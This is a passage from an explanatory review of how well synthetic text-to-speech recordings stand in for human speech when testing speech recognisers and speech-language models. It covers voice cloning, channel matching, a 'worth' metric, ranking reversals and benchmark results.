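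The researchers listened to a sample of 500 false alarms. In some, the TTS system had not pronounced the last R in "officers" clearly, so the recogniser wrote "offices". In others it had dropped the ending of "asked", or pronounced the name "Marley" differently from the human reader.

The choice of TTS system made a large difference. The robotic-sounding eSpeak caused false alarms in 32% of tests and Google's system in 17%. Lau and colleagues cite a finding that developers expect a testing tool's false alarm rate to be below 10%, because each false alarm can send them looking for a fault that doesn't exist. All four systems are now old, but a study of Turkish found that newer ones have not solved the problem.

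### Synthetic twins

Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, asked which missing properties make synthetic test recordings misleading. They took 507 Turkish recordings from Common Voice. For each one they made a series of synthetic copies, or twins, that came closer to the original one step at a time:

1. A stock voice built into the TTS system XTTS.
2. The built-in voice with the pitch closest to the speaker's.
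3. A clone of the speaker, made from a different recording of the same person.
4. The clone with the original's channel. Software copied the recording's balance of high and low frequencies, its background noise and its loudness, then compressed the result to MP3.
5. The clone with the channel and the speaker's speaking rate.

They also made two versions outside this series. One added the channel to the stock voice, to separate the channel's effect from the clone's. The other was an oracle clone, made from the same recording it was meant to copy, which shows the best that cloning could do.

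Six recognisers transcribed all the versions. The team compared the results with those for the human recordings at four levels, and set a pass mark for each before computing any results:

| Level | Question | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Do the recognisers come in the same order? | Kendall's τ of at least 0.80, and at least 90% of clearly different pairs in the right order |
| Error level | Is each recogniser's WER about right? | Within 2 points for at least 80% of recognisers |
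| Sentence difficulty | Are the same sentences hard? | Spearman's ρ of at least 0.60, and at most 20% false alarms |
| Calibration | Can a formula convert synthetic WERs into human ones? | Average error of at most 3 points for a recogniser left out of the fitting |

Kendall's τ compares every pair of recognisers. If C pairs are in the same order on both tests and D pairs are in the opposite order,

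τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Six recognisers form 15 pairs, so a single swap gives τ = (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87. Spearman's ρ, called sentence agreement below, compares the order of the sentences from easiest to hardest. It is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. In this study, a false alarm was any case in which a recogniser made an error only on the synthetic version, a looser definition than Lau and colleagues used.

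### The worth of a test set

The team also expressed the quality of a synthetic test set as a number of human recordings, which they call its worth. Let W be a recogniser's WER on all the human recordings, W(n) its WER on n of them chosen at random, and W(S) its WER on the synthetic set. The worth is the n for which

average of |W(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|,

with both sides averaged over the recognisers.

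If the WER measured on 25 random human recordings is typically off by 4 points, the WER measured on 100 would typically be off by 2, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A synthetic set that is off by 4 points is then about as accurate as 25 human recordings, and one that is off by 2 is about as accurate as 100, however many sentences it contains.

The table gives the results for XTTS, with 95% intervals for sentence agreement:

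| Version of the 507 sentences | Sentence agreement | False alarms | Synthetic minus human WER | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | 0.38 (0.30–0.46) | 24% | −5.7 points | 9 |
| Pitch-matched voice | 0.38 (0.30–0.46) | 23% | −7.9 | 5 |
| Stock voice with channel | 0.35 (0.26–0.44) | 24% | −1.8 | 45 |
| Clone | 0.44 (0.35–0.52) | 25% | +0.5 | 32 |
| Clone with channel | 0.44 (0.35–0.52) | 26% | +5.2 | 19 |
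| Clone with channel and rate | 0.41 (0.33–0.49) | 29% | +13.5 | 3 |
| Oracle clone | 0.51 (0.43–0.58) | 24% | +0.5 | 32 |
| The human recordings | 1 | – | 0 | 251 |

The human recordings are worth 251, not 507, because they are not a random sample. The team could use only sentences for which it found another recording by the same speaker, and these differed slightly in difficulty from the full set of 743.

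More than 500 sentences in a stock voice were no better for estimating a recogniser's WER than nine random human recordings would have been. The stock voice was too easy to recognise, though adding the channel removed most of the resulting error. For the clones, the average difference from human speech was only 0.5 points because larger differences in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Individual recognisers did better or worse on the clones than on people by 3.6 points on average, so the clones were only as informative as 32 human recordings.

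Matching the speaking rate made the results much worse. This doesn't show that timing is unimportant, because XTTS's speech may be less clear when software changes its speed.

The channel brought the recognisers' WERs on the stock voice 3.9 points closer to the human ones, and this effect is fairly certain (95% interval 2.8 to 4.5). The XTTS clone raised sentence agreement by 0.055, but the interval runs from −0.022 to 0.132, so there may have been no gain. The oracle clone's gain of 0.124 over the stock voice is much clearer (0.046 to 0.208).

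### Cloning the speaker and matching the channel

The team repeated the main steps with two other TTS systems, Chatterbox and VoxCPM2, whose clones were closer to the speakers' voices. They also repeated the analysis with 19 recognisers, which measures each sentence's difficulty more reliably.

| Version | Sentence agreement, 19 recognisers | Average size of WER error, 19 recognisers | Worth, 6 recognisers | Worth, 19 recognisers |
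|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voice | 0.40 | 5.3 points | 9 | 10 |
| XTTS, clone | 0.48 | 2.5 | 32 | 60 |
| XTTS, clone with channel | 0.47 | 4.9 | 19 | 22 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice | 0.47 | 2.5 | 56 | 66 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice with channel | 0.41 | 5.1 | 26 | 21 |
| Chatterbox, clone | 0.62 | 3.2 | 21 | 23 |
| Chatterbox, clone with channel | 0.58 | 1.9 | 122 | 70 |
| VoxCPM2, stock voice | 0.56 | 13.4 | 2 | 2 |
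| VoxCPM2, clone | 0.65 | 9.3 | 3 | 4 |
| VoxCPM2, clone with channel | 0.61 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |

Cloning the speaker raised sentence agreement with all three systems. For Chatterbox and six recognisers, it rose from 0.41 to 0.55 (a gain of 0.141, interval 0.055 to 0.221). A likely reason is that each person finds particular sounds and words harder to say clearly, and a good clone reproduces some of these difficulties, so recognisers get some of the same sentences wrong.

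Sentence agreement depends only on how the sentences rank by WER. If three sentences have WERs of 10%, 20% and 40% when a person reads them and 5%, 10% and 20% when a TTS system does, the ranking is the same, so agreement is perfect, but the synthetic average is half the human one. VoxCPM2's clones came close to this. They had the highest sentence agreement in the study, but the six recognisers' WER on them was 10.2 points too low, so the set was worth only three recordings.

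The channel has nearly the opposite effect. Noise and missing frequencies make most sentences harder, which raises the average WER but doesn't much change the sentences' order of difficulty. In several conditions, adding the channel even lowered sentence agreement slightly.

Ordinary noise from a standard collection had a similar effect. Another TTS system, Piper, produced a voice that was much too easy to recognise. Adding noise or echo to it raised its worth from 4 to between 31 and 39, but lowered its sentence agreement from 0.48 to about 0.40.

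### When adding the channel hurts

Because noise and filtering mostly make speech harder to recognise, they help only if the synthetic speech is too easy. Chatterbox's stock voice was already about as hard as human speech. Adding noise and filtering made it too hard and cut its worth from 56 recordings to 26.

Adding the channel to cloned speech applies part of it twice, because a voice-cloning system copies some of the room and microphone sound from its sample. This probably explains why the XTTS clone, which had about the right average WER, became 5.2 points too hard. Chatterbox's clones were still easier than human speech, and adding the channel raised their worth from 21 to 122.

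The team found the same pattern in VoxForge, another collection of Turkish volunteers' recordings. The version of Common Voice they used doesn't identify speakers, so a program had to match them by voice. VoxForge groups its recordings into sessions with one speaker each, which removes the uncertainty of that matching.

| Chatterbox on VoxForge | Sentence agreement | Worth (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
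| Stock voice | 0.31 | 8 (3–18) |
| Clone | 0.50 | 52 (30–76) |
| Clone with channel | 0.53 | 54 (26–95) |
| The human recordings | 1 | 156 |

Here the stock voice was 4.5 points harder than human speech, and the channel widened that gap by another point. The cloned voice was 2.3 points easier than human speech, and the channel narrowed that gap by 1.1 points.

### How certain the worth is

The best result, 122 recordings, has a 95% interval from 49 to 239. Even the human recordings' worth, 251, has an interval from 66 to 446. With 19 recognisers, the best set was worth only 70 recordings. The 122 and the 70 are each the highest score among a dozen or more versions that the team tested on the same sentences, so luck probably raised them somewhat.

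A high worth can also come from errors that happen to cancel. Cloning made Chatterbox's speech easier and the channel made it harder, so the combined result was near the human level. These two effects might not balance as well for another TTS system or another kind of recording.

No synthetic set can reach perfect sentence agreement. Two versions of the oracle clones, generated with different random seeds, agreed with each other at only 0.69. Six recognisers also give a noisy measure of how hard a sentence is, which limits observable agreement to about 0.80. Dividing each set's agreement by this limit gives 0.48 for stock voices, 0.55 for XTTS clones and 0.63 for oracle clones.

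The researchers compared the human and oracle-clone WERs sentence by sentence and found that the remaining difference had almost no relation to speaking rate, background noise, pauses or the quality of the clone. It doesn't come from a few unusual recordings either, and volunteers had clearly misread only 5 of the 507 sentences. It probably comes from details of how a person says a particular sentence on a particular occasion, which a clone made from another recording can't copy.

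### A conclusion that human recordings reversed

Synthetic test voices can also favour one kind of system over another. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked speech models questions that a recording didn't answer, which a reliable model should decline to answer. They compared a cascade of Whisper-medium and a Qwen2.5 text model with Qwen2-Audio, an end-to-end model that receives the sound directly.

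The first test used synthetic recordings and mostly machine-written questions. Both systems, a cascade and Qwen2-Audio, were instructed to decline if the recording didn't contain the information. The cascade invented answers to 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 17.5% and refused 61.7%.

The cascade's text model had received only a transcript, so the recordings must have contained enough information to tell the two kinds of question apart. This suggested that Qwen2-Audio processed the speech well enough but reasoned badly about it.

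The team then switched to recordings of 40 people and to questions that human writers had designed to look answerable. The cascade invented answers to 67.7% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio to 69.8%. The cascade's advantage had disappeared, but both the voices and the questions had changed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the voices.

To separate the two causes, the team chose 26 paragraphs that had both a human and a synthetic recording. They cut all the recordings to 30 seconds, the most that Qwen2-Audio can process, and asked the same 214 questions, 126 of them unanswerable, about both versions.

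| System and instruction | Invented answers, synthetic | Invented answers, human | Correct answers, synthetic | Correct answers, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, told to decline if unsure | 11.1% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 71.6% |
| Cascade, plain question | 64.3% | 87.3% | 94.3% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio, told to decline if unsure | 78.6% | 72.2% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio, plain question | 92.1% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 81.8% |

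The first two columns cover the unanswerable questions and the last two the answerable ones. With the instruction to decline, on 72 questions the cascade invented an answer only when a person had read the paragraph, and on 3 only when the synthetic voice had. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. Qwen2-Audio invented answers slightly less often on human speech, but that difference could easily be chance.

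The cascade used the same text model and questions in both conditions, so the change must have come from Whisper's transcripts. Whisper made more mistakes on human speech, such as writing "Ontario" for "Monterey" and "Can Balik" for "Khanbaliq". The study doesn't show exactly how such mistakes lead a text model to invent answers. But the cascade's good result on synthetic speech depended on that speech being easy to transcribe, and it wasn't evidence that Qwen2-Audio's weakness was in reasoning.

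Qwen2-Audio's result had changed for a different reason. Its rate of invented answers rose from 17.5% to 78.6% when the team replaced the machine-written questions but kept the recordings synthetic. The passages and recording lengths also differed, so this comparison is less exact than the comparison between voices.

The study covers only two systems, both built from Qwen models, and one TTS system, whose recordings come from a collection published in 2018. All the recordings are of English text read aloud by people or machines. A newer synthetic voice or a better recogniser could make the effect much smaller. Tests by Dao and colleagues also showed that cascades do not always lose their advantage on human speech.

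### When rankings hold

Two recognisers can keep their order even if synthetic speech gives the wrong WER for both. Suppose recognisers A and B have WERs of a and b on human speech, and synthetic speech changes these by dA and dB. The difference between them on the synthetic test is

(b − a) + (dB − dA).

If synthetic speech affects both recognisers equally, the second bracket is zero and the ranking is correct. If it affects them unequally, the ranking can be trusted only when the gap between the recognisers on human speech is larger than the difference between the two effects.

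*2M-BELEBELE* (Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, SeamlessM4T and MMS on human recordings in 22 languages and on synthetic copies made with Meta's MMS text-to-speech system. In Spanish, the synthetic copies reversed the ranking of Whisper and SeamlessM4T. On human speech, Whisper's WER was 3.4% and SeamlessM4T's was 6.3%. Synthetic speech raised Whisper's WER by 6.6 points but SeamlessM4T's by only 2.8. Whisper's 2.9-point lead was too small to offset this, so its WER on synthetic speech was 0.9 points higher than SeamlessM4T's.

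The three recognisers ranked differently on synthetic and human speech in 10 of the 22 languages, counting one tie. Synthetic speech was usually harder in this study, raising the average WER across all 22 languages by 4.2 points for SeamlessM4T, 6.1 for Whisper and 7.6 for MMS. In six of the ten languages, the recognisers that changed places had been within 1.5 points of each other on human speech, so some of these changes might also occur between two sets of human recordings. The large reversal in Spanish is harder to explain this way. Costa-jussà and colleagues chose to record people for their own benchmark, which covers 74 spoken languages.

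Tuncer and colleagues compared recognisers that were much further apart, from the smallest Whisper model to one of the largest. On Common Voice, all the Chatterbox versions put the six recognisers in the correct order. With 19 recognisers, τ was at least 0.80 for every version except VoxCPM2's stock voice, which had 0.78. Even VoxCPM2's clones, which measured WER only as well as three or four recordings would, had a τ of 0.85.

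Rankings also mostly held in Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxPrivacy*, a benchmark for voice assistants that several people share. One user tells the assistant a secret, and the test checks whether the assistant reveals it to someone else. CosyVoice 2 synthesised the 7,107 test items, and 18 volunteers recorded 586 of the scripts as a check. The table shows how often models obeyed a direct request in English to keep a secret:

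| Model | Synthetic voices | Human voices |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, fine-tuned by the team | 88.1% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 72.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4% | 31.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 26.9% | 16.7% |

With human voices, four of the six models kept their rank, but the top two swapped. The team had fine-tuned its own model on synthetic dialogues made the same way as the test, which may have helped it on the synthetic version, much as a familiar voice helped models in the single-voice story tests. On a harder task, in which the assistant may share a secret only with the person who told it, the fine-tuned model stayed first with human voices. The models that did no better than guessing on synthetic speech also did no better than guessing on human speech.

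Iyer, Wang and Koyejo (2026), in *SCENEBench*, likewise report that the overall order of five models held on natural recordings. This is weaker evidence about synthetic speech, because only one of the benchmark's four tasks, transcribing sentences that switch between languages, uses a TTS system. On that task, GPT-4o and Gemini were almost level at the top on synthetic speech, ahead of Audio Flamingo 3. On human recordings, Gemini was first, Audio Flamingo 3 second and GPT-4o third, while the two weakest models stayed at the bottom. The human test had only 20 clips and used partly different languages, so the changes at the top may mean little.

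### Simulated accents and noise

Tay and colleagues point out that benchmarks for accents, noise and echo often start from TTS audio. This lets developers produce any combination of voice and background on demand. But Michel and colleagues found that the accent labels of ready-made voices can be wrong. A recogniser could therefore do well on a test of "Indian" voices even if it can't handle Indian English.

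Simulated noise is less of a problem, because software can add it to human recordings as easily as to synthetic ones, as in WildASR. The Piper results suggest that adding noise to synthetic speech can give a realistic overall WER even when the recogniser fails on different sentences than it would with human speech.

### Clones of benchmark speakers

Clones may agree with a human benchmark partly because recognisers have adapted to that benchmark. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 openly available recognisers, mainly on speeches from the European Parliament. The official transcripts contain mistakes, such as "Mr President" where the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President". Some of the highest-scoring recognisers reproduced such mistakes, although they could transcribe the missing words when given only a short piece of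 the recording.

Clones of the benchmark's speakers triggered the same behaviour, while generic synthetic voices and new speakers from the same parliament often triggered it less. A test set of clones could therefore reproduce a recogniser's benchmark score, including the part that comes from learning patterns specific to the benchmark. Tuncer and colleagues did not check for this, and one of their six recognisers had been trained on Common Voice. A company that wants to know how a recogniser will handle its customers' speech should clone people from its own recordings rather than from a public benchmark.

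### Using a synthetic test set

How far developers can rely on synthetic recordings depends on what they want to learn:

| Purpose | Evidence | Check with human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out much weaker models | Rankings of widely separated models mostly held | A small sample |
| Choosing between similar models | The order changed in 10 of 22 languages | Test both models on people |
| Estimating an error rate | The best sets were worth 70 to 122 recordings, and many were worth fewer than 10 | Measure the difference on a human sample |
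| Finding sentences that fail | About a quarter of the Turkish tests were false alarms | Have a person read the failed sentences |
| Comparing a cascade with an end-to-end model | Human voices removed the cascade's advantage in one study | Ask the same questions in human voices |

Re-recording the failed sentences removes false alarms, but it misses sentences that a recogniser gets right from a synthetic voice and wrong from a person. For children's speech, these missed errors would probably be the more common problem.

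Tuncer and colleagues recommend starting with a small set of human recordings from the intended use. The developer clones those speakers with several TTS systems and compares the systems by their worth on the sample. The developer adds channel effects only if the cloned speech is still easier to recognise than the human recordings. Anyone publishing the results should name the TTS system and voices, and report how well the synthetic set agreed with the human sample. It is safer to choose the TTS system on one part of the sample and measure its worth on another.

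The team has not yet worked out how large the human sample must be, which affects whether the method is worthwhile. A developer with a hundred transcribed human recordings gains little from replacing them with a synthetic set that is about as useful.

Combining the two can help somewhat. The developer measures the average difference between human and synthetic results on the paired sentences and uses it to correct the result from a much larger synthetic set. With the best weighting, this reduces the variance of the estimated WER to

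1 − r²

times its previous value, where r is the correlation between the human and synthetic WERs of the same sentence. If r is 0.55, about the sentence agreement of the Chatterbox clones, the variance falls to 70%. A hundred human recordings would then be about as informative as 143, provided that the additional synthetic sentences resemble the ones people recorded.
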